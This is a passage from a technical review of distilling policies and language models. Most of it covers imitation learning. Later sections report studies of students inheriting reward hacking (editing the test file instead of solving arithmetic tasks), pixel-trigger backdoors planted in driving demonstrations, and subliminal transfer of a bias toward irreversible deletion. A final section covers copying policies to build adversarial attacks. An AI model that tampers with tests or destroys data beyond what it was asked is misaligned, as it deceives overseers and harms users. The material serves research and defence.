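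*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) keeps the expert's inputs but lowers its reward when the student can't predict its actions. In Mammadov and colleagues' tests, this raised the student's success to 74% in TunnelVision but left it at 37% in Corners. It also made the expert slightly worse at both tasks. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) describes how more privileged information makes a language-model expert perform better but can make it harder to imitate. Its method therefore restricts the expert to actions the student could nearly reproduce.

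An experimenter can also withhold information from the demonstrator. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) argues that a demonstrator without full details of the task has to explore, and that the student can learn to explore from its recordings.

### Distillation or direct reinforcement learning?

Developers who have no good expert for the student's inputs can train the student directly on rewards. Song and colleagues studied when this is worth the extra computation. They focused on tasks where the student's observations reveal most of the hidden state, and left out tasks that require deliberate search.

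In one mathematical model, the expert knows the true state, while the student sees an observation that identifies it except with a small probability δ, when it may be misleading. If the world is deterministic, a student that has worked out the state can keep track of where its actions lead. With enough memory, its total loss stays roughly proportional to δ, however long the episode. If the world is random, earlier observations are less informative about the present. In the worst case, the student risks a wrong guess at every step, so its chance of departing from the expert's behaviour grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, even with a longer memory. Reinforcement learning copes better in random worlds because it looks for the best response to an uncertain observation instead of trying to match an expert that was never uncertain.

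The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. The students learned to move a simulated walker, dog and humanoid from the last three camera images, while the experts had access to the full state. Without added noise, DAgger achieved the best return on all three bodies and learned faster than direct reinforcement learning. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motor commands of the dog and the humanoid, reinforcement learning narrowed DAgger's lead as the noise increased and outperformed it at the higher noise levels.

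Cloning's losses also grew strongly with episode length. This did not happen in Foster and colleagues' experiments, because the students could represent their experts exactly. A student that lacks information the expert has may not be able to do this, so its errors can compound even when it has plenty of data.

Students sometimes learned best from an expert trained under conditions different from their own. When the student's environment had a noise level of 0.2, experts trained with more noise produced better students, by a wide margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. Song and colleagues argue that training with noise makes an expert act more consistently across similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses those states. The benefit disappeared when the student's environment had no noise.

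*When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 16 tasks. Learning from an expert had clear advantages on the hard tasks but was not better on every task.

### Why it works for cars and legged robots

Privileged experts have been most successful in robotics. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a driving agent that received the exact layout of a simulated town and everyone's position in it. This agent then taught a student that had only camera images. The student was the first to complete every task in the original benchmark for the CARLA driving simulator, and it committed about a tenth as many infractions as earlier systems.

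The method works here because most of the expert's private information is also in the student's images, though in a form that is harder to use. A camera shows the road and the nearby cars, but the student has to learn to work out their positions from pixels. The expert can learn to drive without having to learn this too.

Some information is harder to recover from sensors. Özsüer, Akgün and Güney (2023), in *Privileged to Predicted*, replaced a driving agent's privileged inputs with predictions, and found that the intended route and the zones where the car must stop were crucial. A camera can't show a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. An expert that knows the pavement behind the lorry is empty has no reason to slow down, so its demonstrations wouldn't teach caution at blind spots.

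Legged robots have to infer some things from experience. In simulation, the expert can be given the friction of the ground, but a real robot has no sensor for this. It can detect when its feet slip, so a student that receives several recent joint readings can estimate the friction. Song and colleagues list successful systems ranging from a four-legged robot that learned to walk over rough ground in 2020 to the parkour robots of 2023 and 2024. They note that, in the 2020 work, reinforcement learning without privileged information failed to learn to walk at all.

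How well a student learns from a skilled expert can depend heavily on the student's sensors. In Mammadov and colleagues' tests with a simulated running robot, the expert's return was 2,187, but students that saw partly masked images scored −268 with cloning and −484 with DAgger. Students that saw unmasked images matched or approached the expert. Direct reinforcement learning reached 1,824 with the masks in place, so the task was still possible.

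A student can sometimes recover the missing information by acting. In Dai and colleagues' study, the enlarged crop comes from the student's own image, so the student can reproduce it with a single zoom. The researchers rewarded the student for zooming in on the right region, and also trained it to zoom on questions it tended to get wrong without zooming. The student zoomed on 33% of questions with the region reward alone, and on 87% with both kinds of training. On one benchmark of small details, it did as well with the regions it chose as with the correct ones.

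### A student too small for the expert

A student may also receive all the right information but be unable to use it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that distillation can fail even with unlimited samples, using an expert that always outputs 0 and a student that can only output 1. But if the student can match the expert perfectly, very few samples are enough.

A student too simple to copy all of the expert's decisions must get some wrong, and ordinary imitation may lead to mistakes in the decisions that matter most. Suppose the expert pushes left in 90% of the states it visits and right in the other 10%, but the student can only push the same way every time. A wrong push loses 1 point in the common states and 50 in the rare ones. The student that agrees with the expert most often always pushes left, and loses an average of 0.1 × 50 = 5 points per decision. A student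 that always pushed right would lose only 0.9. (This ignores the effect of each push on later states.) The most faithful copy of a given size is therefore not always the best policy of that size. VIPER partly corrects for this by giving more weight to states where a mistake could lead to a large loss.

A student that is too simple is mathematically similar to one that observes too little. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a language model must use a single probability for a whole group of prompts, even though the prompts call for different answers. The best it can do is compromise, like the student in front of the doors.

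A very confident expert may be a worse teacher. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. When a small student cannot learn the pattern behind some examples, continued training can make it memorise their noise. An expert that is uncertain about those examples can reduce this memorisation. The analysis doesn't cover policies.

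Even so, a small network can perform better if it learns from an expert than if it learns from rewards alone, as Rusu and colleagues' compressed Atari agents did.

### Wrong labels in unfamiliar states

DAgger has the expert label the states that the student reaches, including ones the expert would never reach. A trained network returns an action for any input, but it learned good actions only for the kinds of state it encountered in training. For example, a skilled cart-pole policy keeps the pole within a few degrees of vertical. It last encountered steep leans early in training, when it was still bad at the task, and later updates may have changed how it responds to them. Planners are less vulnerable because they compute a new action for each state.

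Even a small region of bad labels can ruin a student's performance. Weihs and colleagues trained students to cross a grid with rivers of lava, and the best imitation method earned a reward of 0.88 out of a possible 1. When they altered the expert to give random labels near the goal but correct labels everywhere else, the score fell to 0.02. Because this fault was planted, the result doesn't show how often real experts give bad labels.

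In some of the other grid tasks, students did better with recorded demonstrations than with an expert that labelled the states they reached. A developer with a simulator can check the labels by letting the expert take over from a state the student has reached and seeing whether the expert recovers.

### Surpassing the expert

Rewards can correct an expert's mistakes and teach a student what the expert never shows. **Kickstarting**, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds an imitation term to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss:

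loss = ℓ_RL + λₖ H(π_expert, π_student)

H is the cross-entropy between the two policies, which is large when the student gives low probability to actions the expert favours. The student generates all the behaviour, and the weight λₖ changes with the training step k.

The door example shows why this weight, λ, has to fall. Suppose the student looks with probability q and otherwise opens a door at random. Its average return is 0.9q, and the cross-entropy at the first decision is −ln((1 − q)/2), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. The best compromise is q = 1 − λ/0.9. The student never looks when λ is 0.9 or above, looks half the time when λ is 0.45, and always looks only when λ is zero.

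Schmitt and colleagues adjusted the weight on imitating the expert through population-based training. A group of students trains in parallel, and periodically those doing badly copy the network and settings of better ones, with small random changes. If following the expert stops helping, students with a lower weight do better and the others copy them. On a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, the weight had fallen almost to zero after 2 billion steps. The student went on to score 56.9, where 100 is roughly human level, while its expert scored 39.7.

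That student had a much larger network than its expert, and a large network trained without an expert also overtook the small one. The expert more clearly helped the student learn faster. The student reached a score of 30 about seven times as fast as the same network trained from scratch, but a score of 50 only one and a half times as fast. These figures don't include the expert's own training.

Cloning first and adding rewards afterwards can fail because the cloned student almost never looks behind the doors, so it rarely discovers that looking increases its reward. Weihs and colleagues tested a harder version in which one door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code that the student has to discover. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2. The expert always opens the door that gives 2, but the student cannot tell which it is. Pure imitation scored −0.59 and combinations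 of imitation and rewards reached −0.17, although a student that knew the code could score 1.

Their own method, ADVISOR, did earn 1. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, with only the student's observations as input, and uses that policy to set the weight on imitation in each state. The student imitates where the auxiliary policy predicts the expert well and learns mainly from rewards elsewhere. The weight is exp(−αd), where d is the KL divergence between the expert and the auxiliary policy and α is a constant. For the two doors, d is ln 2, so with α = 5 the weight would be 1/32.

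ADVISOR also scored 0.94 on the lava task with the corrupted expert, but that expert's bad labels were random, so they were impossible to predict. A real network that makes the same mistake every time would be easy to predict, and ADVISOR would train the student to copy the mistake. The method did not always beat plain reinforcement learning either. In one realistic navigation task it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning, but in another it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 32%.

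Later methods combine rewards with different kinds of guidance from the expert. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2024) builds distillation into PPO, so the student also learns from the rewards it collects while imitating. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines rewards with recordings that show only the expert's states, and infers the missing actions.

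When no rewards are available, a student needs another incentive to explore. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) infers likely rewards from the demonstrations and combines them with an assumption about the penalty for exploring. With the doors, the demonstrations would show that the expert always seeks the same prize, and the designer would have to specify the penalty for looking.

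## What unwanted behaviour does a student inherit?

An owner who distils an agent wants the student to learn the agent's skill without its faults, but log loss falls whenever the student copies the expert's action, whether good or bad. Unwanted behaviour can reach a student in three ways. The expert's demonstrations may show it openly, someone may have planted it in them, or it may pass through demonstrations that show no sign of it. Screening the data can work well against the first but protects much less against the other two.

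### Exploits of a flawed reward

An agent's coded reward may differ from what its programmers wanted. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the rewards for passing checkpoints and never finished the race. A student that cloned this agent wouldn't finish either. A person asked to win a race would be unlikely to demonstrate this behaviour, so the fault is more typical of artificial experts than of people.

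Developers often filter for quality by keeping only the demonstrations that earned a high reward. This makes the problem worse because it removes failed attempts at the intended task but keeps exploits, which earn a high reward.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) measured how an exploit passes from one language model to another. In each task, the model gets a few numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals a given target. The model can also edit the file that tests its answer, so it can earn the reward either by solving the task or by tampering with the test. The researchers can tell which it did by checking the arithmetic themselves.

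The expert was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were cheats. Students trained on the kept attempts hardly ever cheated at first, but several began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning that used the test result as the reward. One model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Without the expert's demonstrations, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the 7-billion-parameter model was not one of them.

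Faithful imitation should produce this low rate of cheating after cloning, since only about one demonstration in 80 was a cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also reports little cheating after plain cloning in this environment, when 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. But a rare fault is much more dangerous if reinforcement learning follows, as it does in DQfD. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the student tries, and a student that cheats 1.2% of the time has a 70% chance of cheating at least once in 100 attempts. At a rate of one in a million, the chance would be 0.01%.

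The cheating also spread beyond the original task. On a standard set of programming problems, an automated monitor judged 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions to be cheats before any of this training and 38% after it. But a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did not start cheating after the same demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before cloning, the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of problems without cheating, more than with any other remedy they tried. This worked because they had an exact test for cheating, which is available for few real tasks.

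### Faults planted in the demonstrations

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can edit a set of recordings but cannot control how anyone trains on them. Their expert was a PPO agent that drove a simulated racing car from 96-by-96-pixel images. They added a red 3-by-3-pixel patch to some of the images in which the agent accelerated, and left all the recorded actions unchanged. A student trained on this data can learn to accelerate in response to the patch. Researchers call such a hidden response to a trigger a **backdoor**.

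Kalra and colleagues altered 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The student then accelerated in 96% of images with the patch, compared with 31% for a student trained on clean data. In ordinary driving it scored 839 on average, against 841 for the clean student, so testing its return would not have revealed the backdoor.

Scores stayed high until the researchers had altered 70–80% of the acceleration images, and collapsed at 100%. The researchers suggest that training became unstable. A simpler explanation is that at 100% the patch appeared whenever the expert accelerated and at no other time, so the student could learn not to accelerate without it.

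The damage depends on when the patch appears. In one test, it could appear in at most 100 steps of an episode. The average score fell from 833 to 795 when the patch appeared at random moments, and to −4,732 when it appeared at moments when the student was confident in some other action, although scores in the second case varied a great deal between episodes. Choosing those moments requires access to the student's action probabilities, which a product may not provide.

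Checking the recorded actions would not expose the edit, because the expert really did accelerate in those images. Anyone who looked closely at the images could find a red patch, but a less conspicuous patch of random noise still produced acceleration 80% of the time. An earlier attack, *BACKDOORL* (2021), used demonstrations from an agent trained to fail quickly, so there the harmful actions were themselves in the data. (An owner may also plant a trigger deliberately, as a watermark, and then has the opposite worry that copies will fail to inherit it.)

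### Traits that leave no visible sign

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described **subliminal learning**, in which a student picks up a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats their procedure:

1. Instruct a language model to love owls. This model is the expert.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers.
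3. Discard any answer that refers to owls.
4. Train a student on the remaining lists, starting from the same model without the instruction.

A student trained on number lists from a model instructed to favour owls comes to favour owls more than a control student, which is trained on lists the same model wrote without the instruction. In the original experiments, the preference did not pass between different starting models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

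More serious traits can pass to students in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it cheated in a chess task that no player could win honestly. They trained students on number lists it generated, along with its probabilities for the most likely next tokens. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on other number lists.

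A much smaller network shows the effect more clearly. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, using a handwritten-digit classifier with 13 outputs. The expert learned to classify digits with ten of the outputs, and the other three had no meaning. The student started with the same random weights as the expert and learned only to match the expert's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It never trained on a digit, but it classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

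### Why the starting weights matter

Training the expert on digits changes weights that all 13 outputs share, so it also changes the three meaningless outputs. To match those three, a student has to change its shared weights too. If it started with the same weights as the expert, its weights tend to change in the same direction as the expert's did.

A student can acquire a trait from an input that doesn't test for it. For example, an expert and a student might both be networks that output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with starting weights of (0, 0). Training moves the expert's weights to (0.1, 0), which raises its response to the input (1, 0) from 0 to 0.1. That response is the trait. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the expert outputs 0.1 and the student 0. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the student's weights to (0.05, 0.05). Its response to (1, 0) is now 0.05,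 half of the expert's.

If the student instead starts with weights (0, 0.5), it outputs 0.5 for the input (1, 1), so the same kind of step subtracts 0.2 from each weight. Its response to (1, 0) falls from 0 to −0.2, further from the expert's.

Cloud and colleagues' general argument has the same form. Suppose training moves the expert from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever input the student trains on. The expert's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and one step of squared-error training with learning rate η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. To find out whether this is towards the expert, multiply it by Δ:

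Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

The result cannot be negative. So the student moves towards the expert, or at worst sideways, whatever the input is about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this holds only near the starting weights, and that later steps may not keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora measured later steps in the digit classifier. On 78% of them, the update that matched the meaningless outputs also improved digit classification, though the directions for the two tasks were almost perpendicular. When they removed the small shared component from each update, digit accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

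A student can inherit a trait even when it and the expert started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small language models that differed in starting weights, training data and even architecture, but the effect was much weaker than when expert and student were the same model. With the same model, 97% of students in one family favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and the order of training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

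### An expert that deletes too readily

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student can inherit a behavioural tendency from screened training data. The main expert and student both started as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained the expert on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The expert then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories and generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 deletion-related word patterns, and trained the student on the rest.

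The test used 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which the student could choose between destructive tools and milder ones. Three training runs, each tested five times on every task, gave 1,500 trials per configuration. The student's first substantive action was destructive in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

In this test, the student wrote a plan that nobody carried out. In a second test of up to eight turns, the student's actions took effect, and it could inspect files and accounts before acting. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

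Two control students separate the effect of the expert's bias from the effect of distillation in general. One learned from an expert trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from an expert trained on the same 150 tasks as the biased expert, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

| Model tested | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in destruction |
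| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task expert | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible expert | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting expert | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-plan test, the student of the random-task expert, which had no bias towards deletion, showed nearly half the rise. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the plans. The original model's plans used about three and a half tools, while the trained experts' plans usually used one. A student that learns to commit immediately to a single action will sometimes choose a destructive one. When students could investigate first, this effect almost vanished, but the deleting expert's student was still 20 points more likely than the reversible expert's to take a destructive action first.

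The reversible expert is a biased control. In tasks that called for deletion, its student chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, against 1.0% for the original model. Part of the gap could therefore come from the control student being unusually cautious. But over several turns, the random-task expert's student had almost the same first-action rate as the reversible expert's student, so using it as the control instead would hardly change that result.

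The size of the effect is very uncertain. The three training runs behind the 35.5% gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The 1,500 trials measure those three students well but are a poor guide to what a fourth would do. The standard error of the mean across students is about 15 points. Removing a single plan from the training data raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

Dang and colleagues also tried other pairs of models in the single-plan test:

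| Expert | Student | Original model | Three students | Mean rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% | 34.3 points |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% | 13.0 points |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% | 7.1 points |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% | 14.8 points |

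The mean rose for every pair, but only the first rise is clearly larger than the 15.2 points from the random-task expert. The other pairs had no controls of their own, so the general effect of distillation could explain all four of their increases. There is stronger evidence for the 3-billion-parameter student of the larger expert in the multi-turn test, where its first-action rate was 31.3%, compared with 12.4% for its original model. Distilling larger Qwen models into students of the same size also produced rises of 29.3 points at 14 billion parameters and 16.2 points at 32 billion.

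The evidence for transfer between model families comes mainly from a smaller test with shell commands. The expert used chmod as its first command in 95% of file-permission tasks. After learning from this expert, a Qwen student did so in 45% of them, up from zero. There were only 20 tasks, and the control, a Llama student, showed no change.

### What screening can guarantee

Filtering can remove every example of unwanted behaviour that the filter recognises, but it can't guarantee how the student will behave. It was enough to stop the cheating that Khalifa and colleagues studied. Dang and colleagues had a second language model look for any hint of destruction in plans that had already been filtered. It removed 1 plan out of 1,200, and students trained on the rest still chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of trials.

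The bias may survive filtering because a filter checks each plan separately, while the signal may lie in the set of plans as a whole. The word filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting expert's plans and almost none of the control experts'. It left no plans at all for some prompts, so a student might learn from which tasks are missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter kept most of the plans from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter experts and the bias still passed to the student. The actions in the remaining plans don't explain it either, since they were milder on average than those of the reversible expert.

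Sometimes a hidden signal is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced an expert's number lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in one model family, but only 5–36% in another. Someone reading the lists would notice nothing, but comparing their number frequencies with those in an unbiased model's lists could reveal a difference.

Screening final answers can also miss evidence in the reasoning. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model instructions that encouraged cheating on programming tests. They kept 146 responses with honest solutions and used them, without the instructions, to train other models. About a third of these responses stated an intention to pass the tests. After the training, GPT-4o cheated more often, but GPT-4.1, which already cheated often,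 cheated less, so the effect depends on how the student behaved before training.

Rewriting the data does not reliably remove the hidden signal. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), paraphrasing destroys it, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which it survived faithful paraphrases. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to detect a trait without knowing in advance what it is. The method assumes that the expert shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it may not work for backdoors. Its tests also used only one language model.

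Using a student from a different starting model lowers the risk, but Tang and colleagues' results show that it doesn't eliminate it. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both expert and student in ambiguous situations. Their students nearly always obeyed instructions that forbade destruction, so a test made up of clear prohibitions would have missed the bias.

### Small control policies

There appears to be no published test of subliminal learning in a small control policy. However, the argument about starting weights applies to any network trained by gradient descent. Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 units, is also about the size of many control policies. A student that starts from the same initial weights as its expert could therefore be at risk.

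Most students that copy a control policy don't start from the same weights as the expert. An outsider doesn't know the expert's starting weights, and a student of a different size can't use them. The risk is more plausible for robots whose policies all start from the same large vision-language-action model, because an expert and a student would then share starting weights, as Dang and colleagues' models did.

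A control policy also has few outputs through which a trait could pass. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the number of outputs the student matches limits how much a training step can transfer. A cart-pole policy outputs two action probabilities that add up to 1, so each state supplies only one independent number. The same analysis explains that random noise transfers a trait better than realistic inputs because it varies in more ways. Recorded episodes cover a narrow range of states, so a student that queried its expert in random states might inherit more of the expert's traits than one that only watched.

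The effect would be hard to recognise in cart-pole. If an expert tends to drift left, its ordinary pushes show the drift, and a student that copies them learns it by ordinary imitation. A proper test would need an expert with two separate tasks and a fault in only one. The student would train on the other task, using only states in which the faulty expert and a sound one choose the same action. If students with the expert's starting weights then showed the fault more often than students with different starting weights, the fault would have passed through data that contained no sign of it.

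## Can an outsider copy a policy and use the copy against it?

In simulated tasks, researchers acting as outsiders have copied policies well enough to match the originals' returns, and have used copies to make the originals fail. It is less clear how much the copying helps these attacks, since an attacker who can practise the same task may do nearly as well without a copy.

Behzadan and Hsu wanted copies to guide attacks, while Chen and colleagues wanted copies that scored and acted like the target. In *Stealthy Imitation*, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024) copied policies without access to the environment.

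| | Behzadan and Hsu | Chen and colleagues | Zhuang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the outsider starts with | A replica of the environment | An environment in which it can run the target | Neither the environment nor the range or meaning of the inputs |
| What it gets from the target | 1,000 to 5,000 steps of states, actions and rewards | States and chosen actions from normal runs | Actions in response to millions of made-up inputs |
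| How it copies | DQfD | GAIL, after guessing the target's training algorithm | Behavioural cloning |
| What it ends up with | A guide to disturbing the target | A copy with the same return and similar actions | A copy with 23% to 100% of the target's return, depending on the task |

### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers who study stolen classifiers judge a copy by two standards, and Chen and colleagues apply both to policies. **Accuracy** is how close the copy's return comes to the target's. **Fidelity** is how closely its actions match the target's in the same states. A copy can do well on one and poorly on the other. Two cart-pole policies may both score 500 while one keeps the cart left of centre and the other keeps it right, so they push differently in many states. A copy that matches 99.9% of the target's pushes can still drop the pole if its errors compound.

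A competitor who wants a working product needs accuracy, while an attacker looking for the target's mistakes has more use for fidelity, which is how closely the copy matches the target's behavior.

Chen and colleagues repeated the GAIL training until a copy matched the target's return. In one example, the copy from the first round fell short and the next one reached 100%. Their reported 100% accuracy is therefore the best of several attempts, and an attacker selecting copies this way would need a way to measure their scores.

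To measure fidelity, they gave the target and the copy the same states, sampled 100 actions from each, and compared the frequencies. For a target trained with PPO, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was below 0.05 on 97% of states. This is a looser standard than acting alike 97% of the time. Even with their formula, which gives twice the usual value, a copy that pushes left 71% of the time would be within 0.05 of a target that does so half the time, and a copy that pushes left 93% of the time would be within 0.05 of a target that always does.

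They also trained another agent from scratch with the target's algorithm, but its action probabilities were often far from the target's. The copy's close match to the target therefore came from imitation, not just from learning the same task in the same way.

Copying added little here for someone who only wanted a working controller. Before imitating anything, Chen and colleagues had trained 250 agents that did well at cart-pole, because they needed them to guess the target's training algorithm. They report that the imitation step then takes about as much effort as training a new model. When an outsider can practise the task freely, copying mainly provides fidelity, a close match to the target's behaviour. Copying a policy for its good performance is worthwhile when the task is hard to practise or its reward is hard to specify, and neither is true of cart-pole.

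### Turning a copy against its target

Behzadan and Hsu assumed an adversary that can alter the target's observations but not its rewards. The adversary's goal is to reduce the target's return while disturbing as few steps as possible. It first records the target and trains a DQfD copy. It then trains a separate agent that decides, at each step, whether to leave the target alone or make it take the action the copy values least.

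In a second experiment, they used the copies to make **adversarial examples**, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network responds wrongly. They applied the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input number by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction makes the network's current choice less likely. This calculation requires the network's weights. An outsider has the copy's weights but not the target's, so the attack depends on an input that fools the copy also fooling the target.

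For example, suppose the copy pushes right when 0.2x + 0.3v + 2θ + ω is positive, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. In a state with θ = 0.02, ω = −0.02 and x and v at zero, the sum is 0.02, so the copy pushes right. Lowering all four numbers by 0.01 lowers the sum by 0.035, to −0.015, and the copy pushes left. A target with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.2 also switches, as its sum falls from 0.012 to −0.023. The same change works on both policies because their weights have the same signs.

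The table gives the results of both experiments for agents trained with three algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and A2C and PPO2, which adjust action probabilities directly. PPO2 is a version of PPO.

| Target | Steps observed | Return lost, out of 500 | Disturbed steps per episode | Adversarial examples that carried over, per 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.7 | 7.1 | 175.1 |
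| DQN | 2,500 | 488.1 | 8.1 | 78.2 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.4 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.9 | 8.5 | 156.4 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.6 | 8.7 | 151.5 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.2 | 6.2 | 21.6 |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.2 | 8.7 | 173.9 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.2 | 7.8 | 113.0 |
| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.6 | 7.3 | 74.7 |

A loss of about 490 means the pole fell after nine or ten steps. That is close to the fastest possible, since pushing the cart the same way at every step makes the pole fall in about nine.

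However, these losses are weak evidence that the copies were good. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the adversary always gets the push it chooses. Cart-pole has only two pushes, and the worse one is usually the one that a good controller would not make, so an adversary that knew the target's next push could reverse it without a copy. The procedure as printed also has the disturbing agent train against the target itself, which would take many more steps than the 5,000 observed. Finally, Behzadan and Hsu did not compare the results with those of disturbances at random moments.

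The second experiment is a better test because the altered inputs had to work on the real target. With 5,000 observed steps, an example made for the copy changed the DQN agent's push on about 35% of steps. With 1,000, it did so on fewer than 1%. Both percentages are shares of all steps, not of the examples that fooled the copy. Behzadan and Hsu don't report how many did, so a low percentage might only mean that the copy was hard to fool. Random changes of the same size might sometimes work too, because a well-balanced pole spends much of its time near the point where the best push switches from left to right.

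The experiment has no control in which the attacker uses an independently trained agent. In the worked example above, almost any competent controller would have weights with the same signs, because it has to push right when the pole leans right. Adversarial examples made against an agent trained without observing the target could therefore also work on the target. Behzadan and Hsu cite earlier work in which adversarial examples transferred between separately trained policies.

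Their copies also learned partly by practising with rewards, as DQfD students do after studying demonstrations. The published learning curves cover 100,000 steps, 20 times the largest number of observations. The best evidence that the observations mattered is that far fewer adversarial examples carried over to the original policy when the copy had fewer observations to learn from. However, there seems to have been only one copy for each row of the table, so luck in training could explain part of the pattern.

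Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the Atari game Pong, with 1,000 adversarial examples from each network. More examples worked when they came from a copy trained with the target's algorithm than when they came from independent agents trained with other algorithms. Because the copy and the independent agents also differed in training algorithm, the comparison can't isolate the effect of copying. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to similar gradients in networks trained with the same algorithm. If they are right, examples from an independent agent trained with the target's algorithm should also work well. The researchers used such an agent as a control for fidelity but not for this attack.

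### Does the training algorithm have to match?

Chen and colleagues first had to identify the target's training algorithm in order to match it. They used a recurrent network that takes a sequence of up to 200 actions, without the states, and predicts which of five algorithms trained the target. In cart-pole, its average accuracy was 82.4%, against 20% for guessing. It correctly identified PPO 99% of the time and DQN 95%, but only 54% for ACER, which, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities directly.

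This figure may be too high. The team randomly split the data, 50 action sequences from each of 250 agents, into training and test sets, so almost every test sequence came from an agent whose other sequences the classifier had trained on. The classifier could have scored well partly by recognising individual agents. A further test reduces this concern. When Chen and colleagues trained target agents with other learning rates or for longer, the average was still 78% to 80%. With an extra layer in the agents' networks, it fell to 72%, and the rate for PPO fell from 99% to 65%. The classifier would always mislabel an algorithm outside the five.

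Copying appeared to work better when the student and the target used the same algorithm. A PPO student copied a PPO target well but rarely did well with a DQN target, and the reverse was true of a DQN student. Each student succeeded with one target, so the failures can't be due to one weak student algorithm. In another example, a PPO student never reached the return of an ACER target.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Behzadan and Hsu, who used DQfD to copy all three kinds of target. If matching were essential, the DQN agent should have been the easiest to copy, since it learns action values, as DQfD does. But with 5,000 observed steps, about as many adversarial examples carried over to the PPO2 agent as to the DQN agent. With 1,000 steps, over 20 times as many carried over to the PPO2 agent as to the DQN agent.

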